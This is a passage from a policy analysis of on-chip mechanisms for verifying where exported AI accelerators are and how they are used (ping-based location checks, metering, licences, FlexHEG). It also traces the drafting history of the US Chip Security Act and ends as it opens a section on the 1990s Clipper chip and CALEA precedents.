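A signed reply would have exposed the replicas, because a dummy server has no identity key. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then having powered-on chips attest to their identity. An inspector could do this with a laptop plugged into the local network, even at an air-gapped site. Chip attestation is therefore useful to inspectors even without landmarks or precise timing.

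Random return requests would spare inspectors the journey. BIS would pick chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If a fraction $f$ of the owner's chips is missing and BIS asks for $n$ of them at random, the chance of requesting at least one missing chip is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If 30% of the chips were missing, ten requests would have a 97% chance of including at least one missing chip, but if 5% were missing, the chance would fall to 40%. The method therefore suits large diversions, which account for most of the alleged smuggling, better than small thefts. It also depends on a central register of chips and their owners, and embassy staff would have to learn to spot fakes.

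Video inspections are cheaper still, but staff can stage them, and AI can now generate a convincing live feed. An auditor can make faking an inspection harder by making unexpected requests, such as asking someone to open a particular rack.

To compare costs, Feldgoise and colleagues simulated more than ten million scenarios with different assumptions. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. The result is strong within the model but depends on the range of assumptions the team chose. For example, if extracting keys became cheap, determined smugglers could pass every remote check, and inspections would become more valuable. CSET's combination of pings to screen the whole fleet and inspections of the sites that fail seems sensible for now. Inspectors should also visit some sites that pass, since a smuggler with copied keys would pass too.

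### What a standard would need to settle

No standards body appears to have begun a standard for timing an AI chip's replies. At the IETF, where anyone can submit a draft, engineers have proposed a framework that ties a cloud program's credentials to a location and a host machine. It covers programs and their data, not exported chips whose owners may be hostile. SPDM and the IETF's attestation token could supply some components, but neither specifies how to time a reply or convert the time into a distance.

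A standard for location checks would have to settle at least the following:

- The message format. It must define the random number, the signature and the moments when the clock starts and stops. It should also say how much signing time the server may subtract, since 1 millisecond is worth 150 km.
- Protection of the key. The standard needs a threat model, a minimum resistance to extraction, and a procedure for revoking stolen keys. It must also prevent the CPU from signing on the GPU's behalf.
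- The placement and operation of landmarks. Coverage must be densest near restricted borders. Someone has to verify each landmark's own position, publish the rule for converting time into distance, and take responsibility if an attacker gains control of a server.
- Error rates. The standard should set separate limits for accepting a chip in the wrong country and rejecting one in the right country, because a looser threshold improves one at the expense of the other.
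- Missed replies. Operators need to know how often a chip must answer, how long it may stay silent, and how to report repairs, storage and resale. Air-gapped sites need their own procedure.
- A test method. It should specify how many attempts to fake a location, using private cables, proxies and altered software, a system must withstand. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one false location in a thousand gets through, testers would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a single success, some fifteen times as many trials as in the 2018 test.

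## Metering, operating licences and FlexHEG: features still in research

A smuggler can defeat a location check by never answering it. Some researchers therefore want chips that stop working unless an authority keeps approving their use. Others want chips that count their own computation or block their use in large clusters. Governments could use such features to limit the size of training runs or to check that a rival state was complying with a treaty. Ansari wrote that, as of April 2026, nobody had fabricated either of the two leading designs or tested them against physical attack.

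### Counting computation

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs, the basic arithmetic steps of AI computing). Regulators depend on developers' own figures for this number. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check them.

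Counting operations on one chip is relatively easy, because the H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and network traffic. But they were meant for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to falsify the count.

It is harder to work out which operations went into which model. A developer could claim that 80% of a data centre was running finished models when the whole building was working on one training run. Petrie and Aarne would have each chip keep a log with a separate entry for every chip that contributed to its data, and send the log along with the data. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A sees that its own 2,000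 are already in the log. If $L_i(s)$ is chip $i$'s record of the operations performed by chip $s$, then whenever data arrives from chip $j$,

$$L_i(s) \leftarrow \max\big(L_i(s),\ L_j(s)\big) \qquad T_i = \sum_s L_i(s)$$

where $T_i$ is the total behind the data on chip $i$. The log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is very little next to the data that accelerators normally exchange.

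A developer could still stop just below the limit, export the half-trained model, and bring it back disguised as training data for a "new" run. Petrie and Aarne propose admitting large amounts of outside data only if an auditor has inspected it or can confirm that it existed months earlier. With a limit of $10^{26}$ operations and a three-month delay, reaching $10^{27}$ would take ten runs and more than two years of waiting.

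Even a perfect count of computation may be a poor guide to what a model can do. Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it originally. A developer can also train a large model in private and use it to teach a smaller one that stays under the threshold.

### A licence to keep running

An authority can't reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a chip that is off by default:

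1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance is zero.
2. The chip generates a random number, and the owner passes it to the licensing authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and raises its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the chip stops.

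The random number prevents the owner from using a licence twice. The main design also stores no secret on the chip, so unlike ping-based location checks, it has no key that someone could extract. The owner of an air-gapped site could carry licences in on a storage device.

Petrie would scatter thousands of independent copies of the checking circuit across the chip, because an attacker might get past a single circuit with a well-timed voltage glitch. Each copy would control a small but essential function, such as routing data. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the copies without damaging those functions. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 copies would use about 0.5% of the transistors in an H100. Ansari, judging by experience with smart cards and payment terminals, thinks 40,000 transistors is too few for a circuit protected against glitches and power analysis.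 If each copy needed ten times as many, the share would rise to 5%, which a chip designer would notice.

In a milder scheme from RAND, an American research organisation, a GPU with an expired licence would drop to 1% of its normal performance. Ansari notes that RAND compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for a fee. The 2025 proposal *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* combines licences with metering. Each chip would have a budget of operations, and its users would have to apply for more when the budget ran out. According to the proposal, chipmakers would probably include this only under a law or treaty. That seems right, because few buyers would pay for a chip that a third party can turn off.

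### Limits on clusters

Frontier training needs thousands of chips that exchange data quickly. A government could try to prevent large training runs by slowing the connections between chips without slowing the chips themselves. Ansari describes one such proposal, which arose from a request for comment by BIS. Chips would communicate freely within an authorised group but at less than 1 gigabyte per second with any chip outside it, compared with 900 gigabytes per second over the H100's NVLink.

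A security processor on each chip could enforce the boundary by encrypting outgoing data and sharing the key only with approved chips, so that unapproved chips couldn't read the data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic would take around 3% of an H100's computing power.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests a simpler version that needs inspectors but no new chip. Chips in groups of, for example, 128 would keep their fast connections to each other, but each group's links to the outside would carry only enough data for the text a finished model reads and writes. Training a model across several groups would require far more data to pass between them.

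Developers are learning to train models with less communication between machines, however. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and one run synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. These models are far smaller than frontier ones, and it is unclear how far the methods will scale. But a limit on communication that would stop a large training run today might only slow one down in a few years.

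### FlexHEG

An operating licence controls only whether a chip runs. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would let a chip's owner prove facts about a computation without revealing the computation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British government research funder ARIA, describes the design. A guarantee processor, which is a small computer with an open-source design, would monitor the accelerator's data traffic, and a secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. The processor could certify, for instance, that training a model took fewer than an agreed number of operations, without disclosing the exact number.

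Petrie and Aarne recommend building the guarantee processor into the network card that connects an accelerator to other servers, because outside companies could replace that part without redesigning the chip. The most ambitious version would work roughly like this:

1. The developer's software declares each operation as the accelerator performs it.
2. The guarantee processor reads parts of the accelerator's memory and recalculates a random sample of the results to check the declarations.
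3. It encrypts and authenticates data that leaves for other servers, so their guarantee processors know where the data came from.
4. Together, the guarantee processors check the record of the whole workload against the agreed rule and sign the result.

The processor would not need to match the accelerator's speed. Rechecking the work of one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell chip would take about half a percent of the chip's computing power.

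An enclosure with a seal that shows tampering may be enough to support claims about past use, provided inspectors can see the seal. A promise about future use requires a stronger enclosure, which must disable the chip before the owner can remove the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne's options include a capacitor that destroys critical circuits with a surge of voltage and a reactive coating that burns them. With either option, a false alarm would be very expensive because it would disable a working chip.

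### Prototypes

Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that takes detailed power measurements, but report no results from it. An experiment on small embedded chips is better documented. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) put a gate between a processor and an AI accelerator on a reconfigurable chip. A separate circuit board approves each job by encrypting its full list of instructions together with a sequence number. The gate decrypts the list and passes the instructions on only if the list is unaltered and the number is new.

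In trials with a language model running, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 altered or repeated ones. It added about ten microseconds to each job, or about 2 milliseconds to each pass through the model, which takes 210 jobs. El-Hadedy also proved that the circuit's release logic is correct for all inputs, which is stronger evidence than any number of trials.

A small circuit can refuse unapproved work without any change to the accelerator behind it. But El-Hadedy designed the circuit to protect the chip from faulty or hacked software, not from its owner, and left physical attacks out of scope. A reset erases the circuit's key, so an owner who controlled the reset and start-up process could load a new key and approve every job.

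### What is ready, and how long the rest would take

Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms. Several appear in more than one tier because a simple version is closer to use than a secure one.

| Tier | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud providers' records; identifying AI training by its power and network use (with cooperative users); power monitoring; trade-data analysis; physical inspection; refusing cloud access; export controls; reporting-based licensing of training runs |
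| Near-term | Customer identity checks; identifying AI training by users who disguise it; software-based location checks; chip registries; attestation with commercial hardware; external limits on cluster size; controls on chipmaking equipment and factories |
| Requires R&D | On-chip metering; attestation of workloads; attestation that resists states; proof of training; FlexHEG; off-switches; remote disablement; hardware-enforced licences |
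| Speculative | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval; on-chip networking limits; remote disablement (politically) |

For a multilateral treaty, Ansari's core set consists of metering, proof of training (evidence that a particular process produced a particular model), FlexHEG, off-switches, physical inspection and supply-chain controls. The first four still require research. Physical inspection doesn't, so a treaty could take effect before those four are ready if its members agreed to admit inspectors. The ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, and classified work may be further ahead.

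Ansari expects the research-stage mechanisms to take six to eight years or more, based on CNAS's estimate of the development time plus four years for the chips to spread. Petrie and Aarne's estimates for a hardware change, which apply to both FlexHEG and Caliptra, add up to a similar 3.7 to 7.9 years. The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ansari's four years also come from the CNAS report, which Aarne co-wrote.

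Scher and Thiergart sound more optimistic about FlexHEG. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips, although they too expect most verification methods to need years of research. Much of the difference comes from what each estimate measures, since a tested device can exist long before most of the world's chips contain one. Petrie and Aarne's plan for a version that outside companies could fit would cost $10 million to $100 million, and its separate estimates add up to between about 50 and more than 90 person-years of work.

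In August 2024, researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy held a workshop on such mechanisms. O'Gara and colleagues reported its conclusions, focusing more on unsolved problems than on timelines. The problems include preventing tampering, protecting trade secrets, and fitting a mechanism to varied chip and network designs. RAND's assessment, as quoted by Ansari, also calls for more research into keeping such mechanisms secure when an adversary possesses them.

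Old chips would matter less each year. If the total computing power of Nvidia's chips keeps doubling every ten months, the rate Epoch AI found in an analysis that Petrie and Aarne cite, chips made before a change would supply about 11% of that total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9. But they would still run as fast as before, and anyone who had stockpiled them could keep using them. Ansari also thinks the opportunity may not last, because between about 2032 and 2036, distributed training and new chip factories outside the few countries that now make the chips could remove much of the leverage that makes a global requirement possible.

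### Objections and replies

A licensing authority's signing key would be a far more valuable target than any single chip. Someone who stole it could unlock every chip that accepted it, and destroying all copies would shut those chips down permanently. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign together, using different keys for different batches of chips, and storing backups in several places. These measures partly conflict, because each backup that protects against destruction is another copy that could be stolen. Licences that last for days would give operators time to deal with a network failure, but would also give a thief that much time.

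Sabotage during design or manufacturing may be a bigger danger than attacks on finished chips. Ansari argues that even a state would struggle to edit the circuits of thousands of chips one at a time, but a single hidden change at the factory could affect a whole production run. Open designs and laboratory checks on random samples would reduce this risk, if chipmakers allowed them.

Governments could also abuse these features. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* warns that such controls could let third parties monitor how people use their chips and shut the chips down remotely, and might mainly protect companies' intellectual property. Countries that import chips would have particular reason to worry about American control over the chips. The Chip Security Act excludes kill switches. Petrie and colleagues reply that a FlexHEG's rules could require the approval of a group of states,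 so that no single government could change them. This would reassure the group's members much more than anyone outside it.

A minimum level of service that no update could remove might also reassure outsiders. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the level is hard to choose, because a generous minimum would undermine enforcement and a very low one would be almost the same as none. If the permanent part had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owners' cooperation.

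Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, has argued that software may achieve much of what these hardware features would. His argument is a good one for domestic regulation. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have been developing signed records of how a developer trained a model, which rely on the confidential computing that processors already offer. Petrie and Aarne accept that this approach may be secure enough within one country, where a developer would find it hard to hide a major effort to break it. Cloud providers' billing records can supply some of the remaining information.

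Software-based verification is less convincing between rival states. A signed record shows what a developer ran on one machine but doesn't stop the developer from running something else on another, and TEE.fail showed that an owner can forge the signatures. Purely mathematical proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware, but IFP, an American think tank, calls them "egregiously expensive" for AI.

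Rival states could also send inspectors, and Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace missing technology. The strongest remaining case for FlexHEG is therefore a treaty between governments that want to check on each other but won't let inspectors see how their models work. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also see its most distinctive advantages in international governance. FlexHEG is much more complex than catching smugglers requires.

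### What a standard could settle in advance

Engineers could standardise many of the interfaces now. A licence exchange needs a format for the random number and the signed reply, a unit for the allowance, and a rule for what happens when the allowance runs out. An interface standard can come before the product, as when PCI-SIG finished its specifications for encrypted links and device assignment before Nvidia's drivers supported them. Metering needs an agreed definition of an operation, because the number of operations a chip can perform per second depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Ansari cites Casper and colleagues, who propose seven principles for such accounting but acknowledge that technical ambiguities leave loopholes.

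A standards body could also agree on threat models before a chip is finished. Ansari distinguishes companies trying to save money, well-funded groups outside government, and states with semiconductor laboratories. A standard could require that cheating be more expensive than complying for companies and private groups, and that an attack by a state leave evidence an inspector could find.

Tamper tests are only partly ready. FIPS 140-3 provides a starting point, and in April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the top rating under the FIPS 140 programme, from IBM and Private Machines. None of these devices needed the kind of cooling a modern accelerator does. An enclosure around a B200 has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid must pass through the wall meant to keep an attacker's tools out. Laboratories would need samples of such enclosures to attack before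 they could write a realistic test.

Other requirements depend on measurements that nobody has made. Engineers don't yet know how often a tamper sensor would destroy a healthy chip in a hot, vibrating server rack, or how much a guarantee processor would slow down a frontier training run. According to Ansari, nobody has published a quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limit would block frontier training without restricting legitimate scientific computing. Any numbers a standard set today would be guesses, and if a law adopted that standard, chipmakers would have to build those guesses into hardware that stays in use for years.

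## The Chip Security Act: from a six-month mandate to assessment first

The first version of the Chip Security Act, from May 2025, would have given the US Commerce Department six months to require location verification on exported AI chips. Representative Bill Huizenga's June 2026 version would have the department study the options first, then propose a rule, and impose a requirement only after a year. Congressional negotiators have since put the Act into the annual defence bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

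### How the duty changed

Huizenga's original House bill, the companion to the Senate bill that Cotton introduced the same month, gave Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Companies with an export licence would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. Commerce would also have to study further mechanisms within a year and require any it found appropriate within another two years.

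That study would have covered workload verification (checking what a chip computes) and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The quoted phrase is broad enough to include off-switches and operating licences. The original Act could therefore have led to a requirement for such features within about three years, although Ansari expects them to take six to eight years or more.

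In July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the first deadline to one year. It also removed workload verification and the disabling of stolen chips from the study. In their place, it added a list of acceptable mechanisms, a clause on kill switches and a waiver.

Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) adapted this text in August for that year's defence bill. It was still a rough draft. It would have given Commerce two years to complete its study of enhancements but only one year to report the results to Congress. The drafters had also left the question "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" next to a provision on chip records. The Act did not become law that year. According to The Business Times, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from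 the same defence bill.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new version of the bill on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) linked the bill's new urgency to the indictment of a Supermicro co-founder the week before. It reported a voice vote, but Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* and a letter summarised by American Compass, a conservative think tank, give a count of 42–0. The committee may have approved the bill by voice and recorded individual votes later that day. The 42–0 count is probably right, and neither account mentions opposition.

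The 2025 texts required a mechanism to verify a chip's location. According to extracts in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the committee's March version instead required it to reliably verify whether a chip had gone illegally to a "destination of concern". The June amendment defines such a destination as a country under a US arms embargo, or any other country that Commerce names.

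This goal is easier to meet with pings. In the earlier example, a 4-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore ruled out China, though it could not show whether the chip was in Singapore or Malaysia. If a company moved a chip from Singapore to Malaysia without permission, the chip could therefore still pass, even though the move may be a step on the way to China.

The June amendment, offered in the U.S. House of Representatives, applied the duty only as far as it was consistent with recommendations that Commerce would first send to Congress. The March version had applied it "to the maximum extent practicable".

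| Version | First duty | What the mechanism must verify | Later enhancements |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | After 180 days | The chip's location | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate |
| July and August 2025 drafts | After one year | The chip's location | Commerce must require those it identifies |
| March 2026 committee version | After one year | Whether the chip has gone to a destination of concern, as far as practicable | Commerce may require them |
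| June 2026 amendment | After one year | Whether the chip has gone to a destination of concern, in line with Commerce's recommendations | Commerce may require them |

### Into the defence bill

Supporters attached the Act to the defence bill because Congress passes one almost every year. In mid-July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senior senators planned to add it to the Senate's version along with two other measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of the most advanced AI chips to China for 18 months, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Technology companies opposed all three, and the Trump administration had not publicly taken a position. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

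Senate Democrats voted that week against starting debate on the defence bill, because of its cost and the war with Iran. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) describes the final text as a product of the version it approved in June and the one the House passed on 22 July. This suggests that the full Senate never passed its own version, and that the chip measures depended on the negotiators.

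The negotiators needed Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, to agree. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, reported on 3 December that Scott had signalled support for the first time. Scott then led a public hearing at which senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China. According to The Business Times, renewed criticism of Huang from both parties won support for the package.

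The negotiated text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (Rogers, 2026), came out on 8 December. It runs to more than 4,000 pages, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The negotiators may have changed the June amendment's deadlines and exemptions, so chipmakers and their customers will need to check the enacted wording.

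### The June timetable

If the June amendment became law on 1 January 2027, the latest dates would be as follows:

1. On 1 January 2027, Commerce starts an assessment. It identifies possible mechanisms, analyses their costs, develops incentives for companies to adopt them and recommends a set. It must consult companies in the chip supply chain, security and privacy experts, and researchers.
2. By 30 July 2027 (210 days), Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose and how it would introduce them.
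3. By 28 September 2027 (270 days), it publishes a proposed rule.
4. By 1 January 2028, it issues the final rule and the duty takes effect.
5. By 1 January 2029, it completes an assessment of possible enhancements. It repeats this every year for three years.
6. By 1 January 2031, it may require the enhancements that it identified in the first of those assessments.

The proposed rule is due 60 days after the report, and the final rule 95 days after that. Commerce would have to collect public comments, read them and revise the rule within those 95 days. If an operator pointed out that replies from Indonesia were too slow and erratic for the proposed threshold, there would be little time to run new measurements.

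Commerce's recommendations largely determine what the duty requires. If Commerce recommended only on-site audits, exporters would need nothing else. The May 2025 bill would have required location verification and left the details to Commerce, whereas the June amendment lets Commerce choose both the measures and their details. The amendment also doesn't specify what the duty would cover if the report were late, although the one-year deadline would still apply.

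A more serious weakness of the sequence is that Commerce does not have to study how easily an owner could tamper with a mechanism, or what it would cost to defeat it at scale, until the assessment due after two years. Research to update threat models is part of the same stage. The first rule could therefore take effect a year before Commerce had to analyse the attacks the rule should withstand. For example, Commerce could approve a ping system that relied on the server's confidential virtual machine, which TEE.fail showed how to forge with equipment costing under $1,000.

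Commerce could do this work earlier. The mechanisms it recommends in the first report must "effectively detect diversion and smuggling", which is hard to judge without considering how smugglers would respond. But seven months is little time for this work, given that NIST took about a year to publish a first draft of its threat analysis for AI data centres.

### Which chips, and when

The Act defines the chips it covers by their export-control classification numbers, chiefly 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The June amendment excludes CPUs, network switches, and any product neither designed nor marketed for data centres. The August 2025 draft used marketing as the only test, so a company might have avoided the duty by advertising a data-centre chip for some other purpose.

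Leaving out CPUs keeps the duty from applying to ordinary computers. But a GPU usually relies on the server's CPU to relay its messages, so a rule on pings would have to specify how the CPU's software behaves even though the CPU isn't covered.

The duty applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. It does not apply to chips in the United States. This leaves two gaps:

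- A smuggler could buy a server in Texas, where nobody has to switch on a security mechanism, and ship it abroad without a licence. That would already be illegal, and the Act would do little to help investigators find the server afterwards.
- Chips that were already abroad when the rule took effect would come under it only if they moved again or changed hands.

The second gap would shrink on its own as newer chips made up more of the world's computing power. The first would remain unless chipmakers put the same firmware into every unit and switched it on by default. They might do this to avoid maintaining two versions.

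### Audits, company statements and pings

Under the June amendment, a chip security mechanism can be any of the following:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic statements by a trusted company that it can account for all its chips;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

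In the amendment, an "attestation" is a statement in which a company manager vouches for the hardware, rather than a signed message produced by a chip. A company with its headquarters in the United States qualifies if it certifies that it keeps continuous and secure control of its chips, including during repair and disposal. The July 2025 draft limited this option to American companies and their subsidiaries. The June amendment extends it to any other organisation that Commerce considers reliable.

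The large American cloud companies would probably use this option for their data centres abroad. It requires no change to the chips, and these companies have a lot to lose from a false statement. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so much of the exported hardware might never need to answer a ping. Foreign neoclouds would need Commerce's approval to use the option. Nvidia also imposed its Fleet Intelligence tool on these customers in November, a few days before the negotiators finished the bill.

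Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. It might accept a yearly statement from Microsoft about a data centre in Norway, but require a new cloud company in Malaysia to respond to pings and undergo surprise inspections. The May 2025 bill would have required location verification for both. Varying the requirements by risk should catch more smuggling for the same money, as long as smugglers cannot easily get into the low-risk category.

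Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so an owner could hide the evidence before inspectors arrive. The replica servers in the Supermicro indictment show that this worry is realistic. But "periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits, and Commerce could require them in its rule.

Some countries also have laws restricting which information can leave their territory, and these could apply to a check by a foreign server. Commerce's proposed rule would have to explain how the requirements apply in those countries and allow some flexibility.

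### Reports and records

*Moolenaar Smuggling Case Shows Urgent Need for Bipartisan Chip Security Act*, published by the House Select Committee on China in 2025, listed mandatory reporting of suspected diversion among the Act's main provisions. The March 2026 version still required reporting. Under the June amendment, the final rule "may include" a reporting requirement but doesn't have to.

The 2026 texts also changed when a company would have to report. Under the 2025 texts, it would report when it had credible information about diversion or tampering. The 2026 texts would instead require a report when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, so an unanswered ping could be enough to trigger one.

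That would catch a smuggler who unplugs a chip, but it could also produce many reports about chips that had broken. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would need simple rules for closing such cases.

Every version of the bill also allows, but does not require, BIS to keep a register of all covered chips abroad, with each chip's location and current user. Rehman argues that the register should be mandatory. This is a good argument, because inspectors need a list of chips, as do officials who ask owners to return randomly chosen ones. The June amendment makes a register easier to compile. The 2025 version required only licence holders to supply information for it, whereas the amended version would let BIS demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing an exported chip.

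### Kill switches and hardware changes

The June amendment lists things it does not direct Commerce to do. These include requiring a kill switch, geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area), and location verification that needs physical changes to hardware.

The 2025 drafts worded the second item differently, referring to any "hardware-based" location mechanism. A chipmaker could have argued that this included pings, because a GPU signs its replies with a key in its fuses. Under the June wording, Commerce can require use of a key already in the chip.

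Regulators could not use the Act to demand a better-protected key for location checks, because that would require a physical change, such as a tamper sensor or a new way of storing keys. The first rule would therefore have to rely on whatever resistance to attack Nvidia and its competitors had already chosen for commercial customers. This is understandable, because a new chip design takes about three years to produce silicon, but it limits which attackers the rule could realistically stop.

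The list is also weaker than a ban, because it states only that nothing in the Act "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require a kill switch, not that Commerce may never require one. The amendment leaves the department's other export-control powers intact, and Commerce already decides whether to grant each licence. Foreign buyers who fear that Washington could turn off their chips would have some reason to want stronger wording.

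The amendment treats cybersecurity similarly. The August 2025 draft said it did not require any mechanism that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, and the June text changes this to "meaningfully undermine". Any function that answers outside messages gives attackers something new to probe, so opponents could have used the older wording against almost every remote check. Under the new wording, they would have to show that the added risk was substantial.

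### The waiver

The May 2025 bill had no waiver. The July and August drafts added one, but Commerce first had to try a Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. If the rule failed to deal with competition from foreign chips, Commerce could waive the requirements after giving Congress seven days' notice.

Under the June amendment, Commerce would have to make three findings in consultation with the departments of State, Defense and Energy: that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that its other export-control powers have not solved the problem of foreign chips that the Act does not cover. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

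If cloud companies in the Gulf began buying Huawei chips to avoid American audits, Commerce would need figures for the lost sales and an explanation of why losing them harmed national security more than smuggling did before it could grant a waiver. That test is demanding, but a waiver could cover any requirement in the Act, and Congress would be notified without getting a vote.

### Who writes the technical requirements

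The Secretary of Commerce would set the technical requirements through BIS. Neither the 2025 texts nor the June 2026 amendment mentions NIST, a consensus standard, a test method or a certification scheme. They also provide no safe harbour, so a company that followed a published specification would have no guarantee that BIS would accept the result.

The amendment does not define "reliable verification" or "significant confidence". BIS would have to decide what error rates to accept and how many trials are needed to establish them.

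BIS could choose to use standards. NIST belongs to the same department, and the Secretary must consult other relevant agencies. A rule could require chips to present their identity through SPDM, or require a laboratory to test, under FIPS 140-3, the part of the chip that holds the key. The later assessments also include work that NIST often does, such as agreeing on definitions and clarifying threat models. But BIS would not have to do any of this, and the amendment does not provide for the NIST review that trade associations have asked for.

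The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) gives some idea of how much technical work BIS could do itself. The office estimated that the March version would create work for ten full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 each a year, or $12 million in total through 2031. They would finalise the rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and write the reports to Congress.

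The estimate includes no money for a laboratory or landmark servers. At the top of Avellar and Grunewald's cost range, running a landmark network for one year would use up the whole amount. The budget office therefore seems to assume that companies will run the checks. If BIS relied on chipmakers for the servers, the keys and the technical advice, it would have little independent basis for judging whether the system worked.

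The budget office does not count most of the Act as a mandate. Exporters of advanced chips already need a licence and are not entitled to one, so the office treats a new licence condition as outside the federal law on mandates. It counts only the requirement that companies without a licence supply information, which it expects to cost less than $214 million a year. For a chipmaker that wants to sell abroad, however, a licence condition has much the same effect as a legal duty.

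### Feasibility and speed

The Semiconductor Industry Association objected to mandatory chip tracking in the month of the committee vote, claiming that the technology was untested and might be infeasible. The first claim is stronger, since there is still no published evidence on how well such checks resist a hostile owner. Representative Bill Foster's account of Nvidia's private assurances suggests that tracking is feasible. Foster, a Democrat, was one of the Act's original sponsors, and his account gives only one side of a private conversation, but Nvidia's decision in November to require a tracking tool makes it more plausible.

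A company could comply with the June amendment through audits, which governments and manufacturers have carried out for years, so it is hard to argue that the amendment as a whole is infeasible. It is still reasonable to object that making pings compulsory everywhere within a year would be infeasible.

The phrase "feasible and appropriate" partly addresses this concern. In all the versions, the techniques in the first rule must be feasible on the date of enactment, which stops Commerce from requiring technology that doesn't exist yet. But this also limits the rule to techniques that were feasible a year before the duty begins. If the Act became law in December 2026, Commerce could cite Fleet Intelligence as a feasible technique. If Nvidia released a much more secure method in mid-2027, Commerce might have to leave it for the enhancements stage. A standard written during that year could describe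 an existing method and how to test it, but might not be able to introduce a new one.

Other critics think the Act is too slow. Rehman, who has no legal training and says the analysis is not deeply researched, points out that basic mechanisms might not be required until December 2027, and improved ones until about four years after enactment. Rehman blames industry pressure for the longer deadlines. Huizenga acknowledged in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill had benefited from industry feedback and the administration's technical assistance. The drafts don't show who asked for which change.

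The longer the rule is delayed, the more chips could escape the duty, because any chip shipped before the rule takes effect could be exempt for as long as it stays with the same owner. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, the computing power added each quarter will grow about two and a half times in a year. As Rehman notes, the deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner. It could reasonably start with surprise audits and existing software in the countries where most smuggling occurs.

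A good standard would take longer. The H100's FIPS validation took more than two years, even though the requirements already existed. One year is enough to write audit rules and adopt a tool that a chipmaker already offers, but it is probably too short to agree on a threat model for location checks, write a test and have laboratories apply it. A tested standard is therefore unlikely before the enhancements stage.

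## The Clipper chip and CALEA: two US precedents from the 1990s

The US government had tried to make commercial equipment serve its own purposes before the Chip Security Act was proposed. In the 1990s, officials who feared that new technology would defeat wiretaps tried two approaches. In April 1993, the Clinton administration introduced the Clipper chip, a voluntary device that encrypted telephone calls but let the government obtain the key. In 1994, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which required phone companies to be able to carry out wiretaps but left the technical standard to industry.

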